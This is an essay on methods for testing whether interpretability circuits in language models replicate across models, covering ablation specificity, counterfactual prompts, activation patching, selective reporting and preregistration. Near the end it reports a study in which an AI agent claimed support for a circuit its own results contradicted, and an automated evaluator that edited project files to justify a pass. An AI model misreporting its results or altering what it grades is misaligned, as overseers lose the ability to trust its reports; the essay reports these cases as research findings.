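specificity gap = (accuracy lost on a task when ablating its own circuit) − (average accuracy lost on it when ablating the other tasks' circuits)

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
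|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

The component circuits were consistent but hardly specific. Ablating the addition circuit found with EAP-IG damaged a model's performance on science questions about as much as ablating the science circuit did. The neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features behaved much like the neuron circuits.

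The makeup of the component circuits partly explains their low specificity. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuits contain about 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Ablating so much of a model will probably ruin performance on almost any task, which leaves little room for a gap. The RelP circuits for the two Gemma models contain more attention heads and had gaps of 13 to 14 points. But the RelP circuits for the Llama and Qwen models also contain many heads, and their gaps were between −1.0 and 1.1, so MLP blocks don't fully explain the low specificity. Li and Subramani tested only automatically discovered circuits. A circuit built by hand from attention heads, like the one in GPT-2 small, might be more specific.

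Indirect object identification was an exception among the neuron circuits, since ablating its circuit did not reduce accuracy. A possible explanation comes from the features in Gemma 2 2B. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the most important features for each example made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the prompt's template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. Two models could therefore have closely matching feature circuits for this task merely because both recognise the template.

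The choice of discovery method had a larger effect than the choice of task. Component circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. In Gemma 2 2B, much of the overlap between tasks would be expected by chance, since two random circuits each containing 22 of the 26 MLP blocks and 2 of the 208 heads would have an index of about 0.63. A similar calculation for Llama 3.2 3B gives only about 0.17. The Llama and Qwen circuits had indices of 0.45 to 0.49, so those models seem to use many of the same components for different tasks.

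### Repeating the comparison on an unrelated task

If circuits for unrelated tasks overlap this much within one model, a match between two models on one task may not be specific to that task. Both circuits may contain general-purpose components, or the discovery method may tend to select the same kinds of components in every model. To check, researchers can compare the source model's circuit with the target model's circuit for an unrelated task, and with the target circuit that a different method finds for the original task. The match scores below are invented.

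| Target circuit compared with the source's indirect object circuit | Match |
|---|---|
| Indirect object, same method | 0.55 |
| Addition, same method | 0.50 |
| Indirect object, different method | 0.25 |

The addition circuit matches almost as well, so only 0.05 of the 0.55 score could be specific to the task. The low score with a different method suggests that much of the match comes from using the same method on both models. The match would be much more convincing if the addition circuit had scored 0.15 and the other method's circuit 0.50. It is better to compare against several unrelated tasks, since a single one could be unusual.

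The unrelated tasks should need a different mechanism, and the target should perform them well. The colour-naming task that Merullo and colleagues studied would be a poor choice, because its circuit in GPT-2 medium shares 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for indirect object identification. Merullo and colleagues took this as evidence of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani object that such overlap could also come from components that every task needs, which only a comparison with unrelated tasks can rule out.

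Researchers can apply the same check to causal effects by ablating the target's indirect object identification circuit and measuring the damage to addition, then doing the reverse. The ablation must leave some performance intact, because if ablating either circuit reduces accuracy to zero, the two will appear equally important.

Li and Subramani acknowledge that sharing components may be how models work. A head that copies whatever it attends to could help with many tasks and still be a name-mover head in the circuit for indirect object identification. A shared head is therefore not a problem for explaining the target's behaviour, provided the roles connect in a way that is particular to the task. It is a bigger problem for transferring an edit, because changing that head in the target could damage every other task that relies on it.

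## How the circuit must respond to changed inputs

Two models can give matching results on the original prompts and still work differently, because those prompts may not distinguish one mechanism from another. Researchers therefore need counterfactual inputs, which are prompts changed in one controlled respect so that the claimed mechanism predicts a definite change in the answer. For each role in the circuit, they should choose such a change, predict its effect on the heads and the answer, and test the prediction in both models.

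### Two rules that agree on ordinary prompts

Wang and colleagues describe indirect object identification by two different rules. They introduce the task as predicting the name that is not the subject of the last clause, but in their account of the circuit, the model removes every name that occurs more than once and outputs the remaining one. The two rules give the same answer on all the prompts Wang and colleagues used to find the circuit.

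The table compares simple versions of these rules. "Output the name that occurs once" only counts names. "Suppress the repeated subject" finds the subject of the last clause, checks that it occurred earlier, and outputs the other name.

| Prompt | Output the name that occurs once | Suppress the repeated subject |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" | "Mary" |
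| Swapped: the same, but "Mary gave a drink to" | "John" | "John" |
| Both names repeat: the standard prompt, with "Mary sat down" before the last clause | no preference | "Mary", as strongly as usual |

Both rules predict that swapping the names will reverse the answer, so the swap is a less demanding test than it looks. The rules' predictions differ only on the last prompt.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts of this last kind. It ranked the wrong name above the right one on 23.4% of them, compared with 0.7% of standard prompts. When the extra sentence repeated the subject instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

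GPT-2 small usually chose the right name, but its average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. A model that only counted names would be wrong about half the time, and one that only tracked the subject would do as well as before, so neither rule predicts this result.

### Prompts on which the published algorithm should fail

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on such prompts. They wrote 200 prompts that mention the indirect object twice and 200 that mention it three times, all of which mention the subject twice. The table gives the average logit differences, including those for the extended circuit they later built for each kind of prompt.

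| Mentions of the indirect object | Full model | Published circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (standard) | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model still clearly preferred the right name. Nainani and colleagues report a figure of about 89% when both names occur twice, but a logit difference of 2.12 on a single prompt implies the same percentage, so their figure was probably converted from an average logit difference and is not the share of prompts answered correctly.

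The published circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain on prompts that repeated both names, where its algorithm should have failed. Nainani and colleagues called this effect S2 hacking ("S2" is the second mention of the subject) and traced it to the way researchers test circuits. To run the circuit alone, they replaced everything outside it with averages. The circuit's duplicate-token heads take input only from the second "John", because no other token mattered on standard prompts, so the averages erased the information that "Mary" had also occurred twice. The S-inhibition heads then suppressed only "John", and the name-mover heads copied "Mary".

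In the full model, which lacks this help, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", whereas in the isolated circuit it gives "John" more than twice as much attention. Heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.10 favour "John" even in the full model, which probably explains why the model's preference shrinks but does not disappear.

S2 hacking could easily mislead a cross-model study. If researchers tested only isolated circuits, both models might answer "Mary" when both names repeat, and the researchers might conclude that both suppress the repeated subject. But the ablation would have produced that answer by removing the competing name. Researchers should therefore run changed prompts through the full models and measure the heads' behaviour there.

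To explain the full model's behaviour, Nainani and colleagues restored connections from the extra mentions of "Mary" to the duplicate-token and previous-token heads. Ten extra connections were enough for two mentions and 20 for three, and the extended circuits reproduced 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference. Both circuits use all 26 original heads, and the original 110 connections make up 92% of the first and 85% of the second.

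These percentages are weaker evidence of reuse than they seem, because the researchers started from the published circuit and only added to it. They also repeated path patching on the new prompts and found that the same heads had the largest effects, which is better evidence. So the heads kept their roles, although the rule meant to summarise them failed.

The model also did better when the prompt named the indirect object first, which the averages don't show. Previous-token head 2.2 attended mostly to whichever name came first. A replication should report the two orders separately, since two models could have the same average but depend on name order to different degrees.

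### A prediction for each role

The next table gives one possible prediction for each of three roles, with a control. Every change is to the standard prompt.

| Role | Change | Predicted effect on the heads | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | second "John" becomes "Alice" | they stop attending to the first "John" | little preference between "John" and "Mary" |
| S-inhibition | second "John" becomes "Mary" | they signal the position of the first "Mary" | "John" |
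| Name-mover | "Mary" becomes "Alice" | they attend to "Alice" and copy it | "Alice" |
| Control for all three | "store" becomes "park" | no change | "Mary" |

The change for duplicate-token heads should affect induction heads in the same way, so researchers need ablation to separate those two roles.

Predictions of no change are useful too. Wang and colleagues took the S-inhibition heads' outputs from prompts with longer openings and inserted them into ordinary prompts. The logit difference barely moved, from 3.56 to 3.57. This suggests that the heads signal the relative positions of the subject's two mentions rather than their absolute positions in the text.

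Some predictions can be numerical. Wang and colleagues found that a simple sum described the effects of reversing the position and identity signals in the S-inhibition heads' output:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity

Each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and identity is 0 for an unrelated name. The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. Wang and colleagues fitted the formula to GPT-2 small's results, so it describes that model and is a prediction only for other models.

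In GPT-2 small, reversing position alone changed the logit difference to −28% of its normal value, and reversing identity alone changed it to 50%. Suppose a target model's normal logit difference is 2.0. If its S-inhibition heads work the same way, the two reversals should give about −0.6 and 1.0. If the heads signal only which name was repeated, reversing position should leave the difference at 2.0 and reversing identity should change it to −2.0.

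### The corrupted prompt determines what patching can find

Activation patching compares a normal prompt with a changed one, often called the corrupted prompt. It can detect only components that respond to the difference between the two. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with a prompt of the form "John and Mary … John".

| Corrupted prompt | What patching can trace |
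|---|---|
| "John and Mary … Mary" | the indirect object's name and position |
| "Mary and John … Mary" | its name but not its position, which stays the same |
| "John and Mary … Alice" | whether a name occurs twice at all |
| "Alice and Bob … Charlie" | all the relevant components |

The choice of changed input can hide a head's known role. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored one head at a time in GPT-2 small and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name-mover heads. When they changed the names in the opening clause, almost every version of the method detected all three name-mover heads. They attribute this to the second change tracing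 where the model processes the names themselves.

Adding random noise to a name is a riskier way to corrupt a prompt than substituting another real name. GPT-2 small's name-mover heads normally put 58% of their attention on the indirect object. After Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second mention of the subject, the heads put 26% on the indirect object and 21% on the subject. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' outputs then recovered only 49% of the lost logit difference, compared with all of it when Zhang and Nanda substituted a real name. They suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism under study by giving the model inputs unlike any it saw in training, and they recommend substituting real words where possible.

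A cross-model study should use the same substitutions in both models, with names that are single tokens in both tokenizers. If a role seems to be missing from the target model, the researcher should, before reporting a failure, try another substitution that changes the information the role carries.

### Interchange-intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention is another name for activation patching. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of activation swaps that produce the algorithm's answer, and it can be high even for a component that does nothing.

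Suppose a researcher makes 200 swaps, and the algorithm predicts a new answer after 100 of them. If the chosen head has no influence, the network always keeps its old answer, so its accuracy is 50%. If the algorithm predicts a new answer after only 20 of the 200 swaps, the network's accuracy rises to 90%, even though the head still has no influence. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for swaps that should change the answer and swaps that should not.

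The most informative swaps are those for which competing algorithms predict different answers. For example, a researcher could insert the S-inhibition heads' output from "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" into the standard prompt. "John" is the repeated name in both prompts, but it first appears as the second name in this prompt and as the first name in the standard one. If the name-mover heads avoid a position, they should now avoid "Mary", and the model should answer "John". If they avoid a name, the model should still answer "Mary". When a model always prefers one of the two names, the two algorithms' accuracies on such swaps add up to 100%, so a score of 85% for position means 15% for name.

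GPT-2 small's average logit difference of −0.99 after this kind of swap favours position. The average does not give the accuracy, because a few large reversals could outweigh many prompts where the answer stayed the same.

### Predictions made in advance, on held-out templates

A prediction is stronger evidence if the researcher records it before testing the target and tests it on templates that weren't used to find the circuit. Holding back a random half of the prompts is not enough if the same templates generated both halves, because the second half would test only new combinations of names, places and objects.

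*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) gives a good example of a wider test. Its circuit makes verbs agree with their subjects when another noun comes between the two. The circuit's sufficiency score was 83% on the original template and stayed between 81% and 88% after five changes, including an added adjective, a longer opening and a longer phrase between subject and verb. The circuit also worked with held-out subjects or verbs. It failed when an adverb came just before the verb, possibly because the heads that produce the answer work only directly after a noun phrase.

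That failure would be useful in a replication because many mechanisms could handle an added adjective, but fewer would handle it and also fail on an adverb. If the target model's circuit did both, the match would be more convincing than one based only on successes.

The study also found that activations from other templates worked in its simplest template, but activations from the simplest template did not work in the others. Researchers who tested only transfer in the first direction would overestimate how general the circuit was.

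Held-out templates must also differ enough from the original ones. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-2 small's circuits for subject-verb agreement fall into two clearly separate groups, depending on the template. A new template that produces a circuit from the same group as the original is an easy test, and averaging over templates from both groups can hide the difference between them.

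The input changes that affect a circuit may differ between models. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* traced a separate circuit for every prompt the model answered correctly. GPT-2 small's circuits for indirect object identification formed two clusters, one for each order of the names, and wording made no clear difference within them. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller clusters based on wording. A study that varied only name order could therefore miss most of the variation in Pythia, and one that varied only wording could miss most of it in GPT-2 small.

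Nainani and colleagues found that GPT-2 small reuses its heads, but they compared only heads and connections. The later study also compared the signals the connections carry, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. When the indirect object is the second name, four heads apparently mark it as the second item in a pair, and name-mover head 9.9 responds to that mark. When the indirect object is the first name, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

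These descriptions came from a language model and are only suggestive, but they imply a test. Rewriting "Jack and Kelly went to the garden" as "Jack went to the garden with Kelly" breaks up the pair, which should weaken the mark.

A target's circuit should not have to pass a test that the source's circuit fails, so if the target's circuit fails on a held-out template, researchers need to know whether the source's does too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* found that circuits often fail to transfer between variants of a task, even within one model. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, circuits transferred in only one direction for six of the seven pairs of variants, and in neither direction for the seventh. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only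 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object.

### How similar the responses must be

The weakest requirement is that changing the input should shift both models' outputs in the same direction. A single such prediction has a 50% chance of being right by luck, and very different mechanisms can meet the requirement. The next table gives the logit differences for GPT-2 small, from Nainani and colleagues, and for three invented target models. The percentages are relative to each model's own logit difference on standard prompts.

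| Model | Standard | Both names twice | Indirect object three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.48 | 2.12 (61%) | 1.23 (35%) |
| Target A | 2.00 | 1.10 (55%) | 0.60 (30%) |
| Target B | 2.00 | 1.90 (95%) | 1.80 (90%) |
| Target C | 2.00 | 0.10 (5%) | −0.80 (−40%) |

Repeating the indirect object lowers the score for all three targets, so they all pass a test that checks only the direction of the change. But only target A responds like GPT-2 small. Target B seems to track the subject and respond little to the repetition, while target C seems to suppress whichever name occurs most often. Comparing the percentages distinguishes the targets and accounts for possible differences in logit size between models.

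The comparison works only if both models receive the same prompts. GPT-2 small kept 61% of its logit difference when Nainani and colleagues repeated both names, but only 35% when Wang and colleagues made almost the same change in different sentences. If one team tested the source model and another tested the target model with different templates, the wording alone could produce a 26-point gap.

The strictest requirement is that the circuit make errors on the same inputs as the model. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits meet it even within one model. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. Under mean ablation, the published 26-head circuit reproduced 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 15.2% of its errors. Overall agreement would still be almost 99%, because errors are so rare. Three automatically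 discovered circuits reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors.

The gap between errors and correct answers remained when Zhang and colleagues compared cases where the model had preferred its answer by equally small margins. This control was needed because errors tend to occur when a model is nearly undecided, and a small disturbance could then easily change the answer. Something outside the published circuit was causing many of the mistakes.

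With 63 additions, each a head at a particular token position, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors on new prompts, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. Random additions of a similar kind reproduced at most 41.3%. Biasing the original circuit towards the subject reproduced 20.4%, so the additions did more than make the circuit err more often.

Some of the added heads carried information about the object being given. For the 137 errors that the additions had recovered, Zhang and colleagues replaced that information with its counterpart from a prompt in which the object was a "snack". This restored the right name in 107 cases. When they repeated the replacement but held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Much of the effect therefore passed through a role that was already in the circuit. Changing an input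 can have a small average effect but still decide the answer on a few prompts, even when the input seems a safe control because, like the object word, it appears in neither rule for the task.

Researchers should require effects in the predicted direction for every role, and of similar relative size on the prompts that separate rival mechanisms. They should not require the two models to make the same mistakes on standard prompts, because the published circuit does not explain most of GPT-2 small's own mistakes. For each model, they should also report separately how often the circuit reproduces the model's correct answers and how often it reproduces the model's errors, because a circuit can reproduce more errors by being wrong more often. When Zhang and colleagues used activations from other prompts instead of averages, the published circuit's agreement on errors rose to 40.6%, but its agreement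 on correct answers fell to 91.2%.

Shared errors are better evidence when the prompts are designed to cause errors, provided the researcher allows for chance. If two models each prefer the wrong name on 23% of prompts in which both names repeat, and their errors are unrelated, the target will still be wrong on about 23% of the prompts the source gets wrong. A much higher share would suggest a common cause, but that cause could be the wording of certain prompts rather than the circuit.

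## Selective reporting of successful transfers

Readers who see only the successful tests learn little about how common a circuit is, even if the test on each target model was rigorous. A circuit can look universal because of which target models researchers choose, which of several definitions of a role they keep, or which results they publish.

### Choosing the target models

*Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) points out that most circuit analysis covers a single model, often at a single checkpoint. Anyone who wants to know how widely a circuit occurs must therefore combine papers by researchers who each chose their own model, perhaps because they had already seen signs of the circuit there.

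When few models are tested, finding a circuit in all of them also leaves much uncertainty about how common it is. Suppose researchers find a circuit in all five models they test. If the circuit occurs in a share p of the models they could have chosen, the chance of five successes is p⁵, which falls to 5% when p is 0.55. Five successes are therefore compatible with a true rate as low as 55% (a one-sided 95% bound), so nearly half of those models might lack the circuit.

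That calculation treats the five models as independent, but success in one member of a model family makes success in the others more likely. If the five came from two families whose members always agreed, they would count as only two successes, and the bound would drop to 22%. If all five came from one such family, the bound would be 5%.

Leaving out failures also overstates how often a circuit transfers. If the researchers had tested ten models and reported only the five successes, the lower bound on the success rate would be 22% with all ten models included, not 55%. Readers can't detect this unless the researchers list every model they tried.

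### Trying several definitions

A researcher can also test the same model in several ways. One screen for name-mover heads might use their attention to the indirect object, another the effect of ablating them, a third their direct effect on the output and a fourth a copying test. Suppose each screen has a 5% chance of reporting the role in a model that lacks it. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

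1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.19.

If four independent screens are run on one target model, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false success is about 19%. With three target models there are 12 screens, and the chance rises to about 46%. Real screens overlap because they examine the same heads, so the chance for four of them would usually be between 5% and 19%.

Requiring a positive result on all four screens would nearly eliminate false successes, but if the screens are independent and each detects a real role 80% of the time, all four would detect it only 41% of the time. It is better to name one screen as the main test in advance, or to hold each of the four to a false-positive rate of 1.25%.

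Running only one test doesn't remove the problem if the researcher chose that test after seeing the data. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes this argument, known as the garden of forking paths. For example, a researcher might notice that the most promising heads in a target attend to both names, relax the definition to allow this, and then run a single test. If the attention patterns had been different, the researcher would have relaxed the definition differently, so the nominal 5% error rate no longer applies.

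The influence of such choices is hard to trace afterwards. *ForkSCOPE* cites a 2022 many-analyst study by Breznau and colleagues, in which independent teams each analysed the same question. The factors that the organisers could identify explained 2.6% of the variance in the teams' results and left 95.2% unexplained. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that circuit-level evidence also does not survive defensible changes to the analysis.

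### Publishing the successes

Suppose researchers make 100 attempts to find a circuit in a new model and 40 succeed. They publish 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures.

| Result | Attempts | Share published | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| Failure | 60 | 30% | 18 |

Readers see 54 attempts, of which 36 (67%) succeeded. Selective publication has tripled the apparent odds of success (90/30 = 3), from 2:3 to 2:1.

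Selection effects also compound. If the circuit is absent in all 60 failures but the researchers try four independent screens on each, they would wrongly count about 11 as successes. With the same publication rates, about three-quarters of the published attempts would then be reported successes, although only 40% of the models have the circuit.

Nobody appears to have measured publication bias in circuit replications, so the 90% and 30% are illustrative. Measuring it would require a list of attempts that includes the abandoned ones. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, and *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) found few outlets for them, one being the NeurIPS workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!".

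Figures from other fields suggest that the bias could be large. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve equations from fluid dynamics and related fields. Of the 232 abstracts that mentioned positive or negative results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and the other 12 mentioned both. This count probably overstates the problem, because authors may leave failures out of an abstract but still report them in the paper.

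Psychology offers a more direct comparison. For a Registered Report, a journal reviews the hypotheses and methods before the researchers collect data, and agrees to publish whatever they find. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which 96% of standard psychology papers had positive results, compared with 44% of Registered Reports. If selection explained the whole gap, it would have multiplied the odds of a positive result by about 30, ten times the factor in the example above. But part of the gap may exist because researchers choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses.

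### Evidence from interpretability research

Lan and colleagues list cherry-picking among the pitfalls of interpretability research. They define it as showing results only on favourable tasks or hand-picked examples, and recommend testing on random or complete sets of data and reporting the negative cases. They also argue that negative results and replications often end up in forum comments, social media threads, chat servers or private messages, where other researchers struggle to find them. Checking existing work takes time and brings little prestige, so few people write it up as a paper.

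Lan and colleagues give the example of the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. A researcher retested it with causal scrubbing, a method that swaps activations that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is right, and the circuit recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference. The researcher's result appeared in a LessWrong comment, with a warning that the numbers were hard to interpret. Someone who read only the original paper would see its 87% figure and miss the later result. Lan and colleagues argue from such examples and do not measure how common these cases are.

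Bai and colleagues provide some counts on a related problem, claiming success without evidence. One of the AI agents they evaluated had to replicate the indirect object circuit. It concluded that its circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit's logit difference was −4.2% of the baseline. For a model with a normal difference of 3.56, that would be about −0.15, a slight preference for the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent had memorised the published conclusion from its training data.

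This example comes from an AI agent repeating a known result, not from a human-written paper or a transfer to a second model. But anyone looking for a famous circuit in a new model also knows which answer to expect, and may interpret weak results the same way.

Seven of the 30 projects in the study failed the check for justifying design choices and conclusions. None of the 20 projects by AI agents passed the check for reporting statistical uncertainty, while six of the ten human-written projects did. In one agent's project, ablating the proposed circuit had 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components, which contradicted the agent's claim that the circuit was important.

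The evaluation left room for selection. To check whether a finding generalised, the automated evaluator could try up to three times to find a suitable new model or dataset, and one working example was enough to pass. If each attempt had a 5% chance of a false success, three independent attempts would have a 14% chance of producing at least one. Every AI agent's project passed these generalisation checks, while some human-written projects failed. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that passing does not guarantee that a result transfers to other models. In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, so they restricted its access to the files.

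### Fixing the plan and reporting every result

Researchers can prevent much of this selection by writing down the target models, role definitions, thresholds, controls and main measure before they test anything. The list of models should cover several families and give exact versions. The researchers then report a result for every combination of model and criterion, as Xu did for four tasks in three models.

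If several definitions of a role are equally reasonable, researchers can apply them all and report all the results, an approach called multiverse analysis. Reporting that a target model has name-mover heads under 3 of 12 definitions, for example, is more informative than reporting only the most favourable result.

Preregistration means recording the plan, with a date, before the test. For example, *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules models retain during pretraining, put every prediction, metric and threshold under version control before the relevant data existed or before anyone had read them. It added later changes as dated amendments and released the whole record.

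They record each prediction in a ledger as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never reclassify an unscoreable prediction as a pass or a failure. The only prediction for an early pilot failed, and it appears in the same table as four successful predictions for the main grid. They also trained models from three more random seeds and left them unexamined for use in a later replication.

### A preregistered study of Mamba-2

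In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) preregistered a study of Mamba and its successor, Mamba-2. They looked for units that respond strongly to boundary tokens, such as the start of a text or a new line, and measured how much worse the models predicted text without those units. The planned grid combined four models, six interventions, seven sets of units, six choices of layers, four tasks and three random seeds, giving 12,096 cells. They ran 6,048 of these and deferred two of the four tasks, as the plan allowed.

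Even if no intervention had any effect, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 300 of the grid's 6,048 cells, so a researcher could easily find something to report. Jiang and Zhang did not correct for multiple comparisons across the grid, but they say their headline claims rest on preregistered cells. They also caution that cells sharing a model or dataset are not independent replications.

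They reported that one of their predictions had clearly failed. They had predicted that at least three of four other measures would pick out much the same units as their own method, with a Jaccard index above 0.4. In all seven models they examined, the index was between 0.07 and 0.15, compared with about 0.05 by chance.

Jiang and Zhang also moved one finding to an appendix, as specific to WikiText-2, after testing it on a second dataset. On WikiText-2, which consists of Wikipedia articles, an intervention on the units that respond to newlines changed the loss by +0.58, −0.05, −0.15 and −0.58 in the four models. This looked like an effect that reversed as models grew. On a sample of the Pile, which also includes code and books, the changes were all between −0.002 and +0.04.

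Their labels also help readers judge the claim in the paper's title. In the largest Mamba-2 model, they found two sets of 254 heads that both had large effects but shared only 13 heads, so neither set could be the only circuit. They label this analysis post hoc because they added it after seeing earlier results, and they ran it only on WikiText-2. The finding is therefore less secure than the preregistered results that held on both datasets.

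They preregistered their predictions but still softened one result. They had predicted a correlation below −0.3 between two measures. It was about −0.44 in the two larger Mamba-2 models but −0.282 in the smallest, where they say the prediction held more weakly. In another model it was −0.023, which they label "weak" in their table instead of a failure. Under a ledger like the one in *Natural Ungrokking*, they would have had to mark both results as failed. They also name no public registry, so readers have to trust their account of what they planned and when.

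### When researchers depart from the plan

In neuroscience, researchers often depart from their registered plans. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, a newsletter on null results and replications, describes an analysis of 385 preregistered studies and Registered Reports on the brain's electrical activity. Of these, 92 had led to published papers, but only 15 of those papers (16%) fully followed their plans. On average, the papers matched 60% of what the researchers had registered.

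Peter Clayson, who led the analysis, thinks busy researchers give little priority to reporting small changes, especially ones they don't expect to affect the results. He does not blame misconduct. A registration is therefore useful only if somebody compares it with the paper. Authors can make the comparison easier by listing every deviation, as Clayson's team did for its own study.

The other 293 registrations had not yet led to papers. Some of those studies were presumably still under way, but researchers may have abandoned others after a null result. Emily Jones, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the analysis, suggests that researchers at least record null results on the registration. If circuit researchers reported each failed target in a single line, readers could calculate what share of attempted transfers succeeded.

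Preregistration has an additional weakness in circuit research. The target model is usually public, so a researcher can run the test privately and register the plan only if it works. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that when experiments are this inexpensive, preregistration supplies the friction that expense used to provide, but this does not stop a researcher who already knows the result. It would be safer to test a model released after the registration, to reserve unexamined training runs for the test, or to have another team carry it out.

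### Classifying failures

Reporting every failure is more useful if researchers also explain what kind of failure it was.

| Result | Evidence needed | Evidence that the target lacks the role? |
|---|---|---|
| The target cannot do the task | it scores below a level set in advance | no |
| The method lacked power | the test could easily have missed an effect of the expected size | no |
| The role is absent | a test that reliably detects the role finds nothing | yes |
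| Another mechanism does the work | interventions show that other components perform the step | yes, if the role is also absent |

If the target model does the task without the role, it must use another mechanism, whether or not the researchers have found it. Reporting only that the role is absent therefore does not explain how the model does the task.

*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a study of the roles of attention heads, distinguishes incomplete tests from negative results. One experiment on a Llama model failed during set-up, before the researchers could insert any activations, so they counted it as "neither a positive nor a negative". None of the heads they tested met all four of their criteria for a role that transfers between prompts. They did not conclude that no such head exists, because their full test covered only about 8 of 15 combinations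 of model and prompt type.

A negative result is stronger evidence that a role is absent when the test has more power. Suppose a role is equally likely to be present or absent in the target model, and the test has a 5% false-positive rate. If the test detects only half of the roles that are present, the role has a 34% chance of being present after a negative result. If it detects 95% of them, the chance is 5%. Researchers can check the test's power on the source model and on artificial models with a known circuit, but the test may still miss a role that has a smaller effect in the target.

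Another mechanism is harder to identify when the target uses different mechanisms on different prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* proposes grouping prompts that the model seems to process similarly, then searching for a circuit for each group. In a cross-model study, this might show that the target uses the source's mechanism on only some prompts.

Classifying failures can also bias the reported success rate. Suppose a study of ten targets finds the circuit in three and shows that it is absent from three. Two more cannot do the task, and the test lacked power in the last two. The success rate is 30% of all targets, 38% of those that can do the task, and 50% of those with a conclusive result. Someone who classifies failures after seeing them could raise the last figure by calling a negative result inconclusive. The plan should therefore include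 the rules for classifying failures, and the paper should report the number in each category.

### Whether strict rules hamper exploration

The main objection to such rules is that circuit research is young and depends on following unexpected leads. Jiang and Zhang, for example, would have missed the finding in their title if they had kept strictly to their plan. Lan and colleagues agree that a free-form start was good for the field, but think researchers now have enough experience to begin settling on minimal standards and revising them as they learn. They expect general methods such as activation patching to last, even if particular techniques change quickly.

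*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* argues that preregistration allows exploration as long as researchers label it. A surprising result is more credible if researchers label it as exploratory and then confirm it in a preregistered follow-up than if they present it as if they had predicted it.

This answers most of the objection, because a replication starts from a claim that someone has already stated. Researchers need freedom when they are looking for a circuit or working out why a transfer failed, but they do not need to change the criteria while testing whether the circuit replicates.

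A more serious drawback is that a fixed definition can reject a genuine variant. If researchers had required negative name-mover heads to attend to all the names, they would have rejected the head in GPT-2 medium that attends only to the subject. They could report that result as a failure under the registered definition, describe the variant as an exploratory finding, and test a revised definition on a model they had not yet examined.
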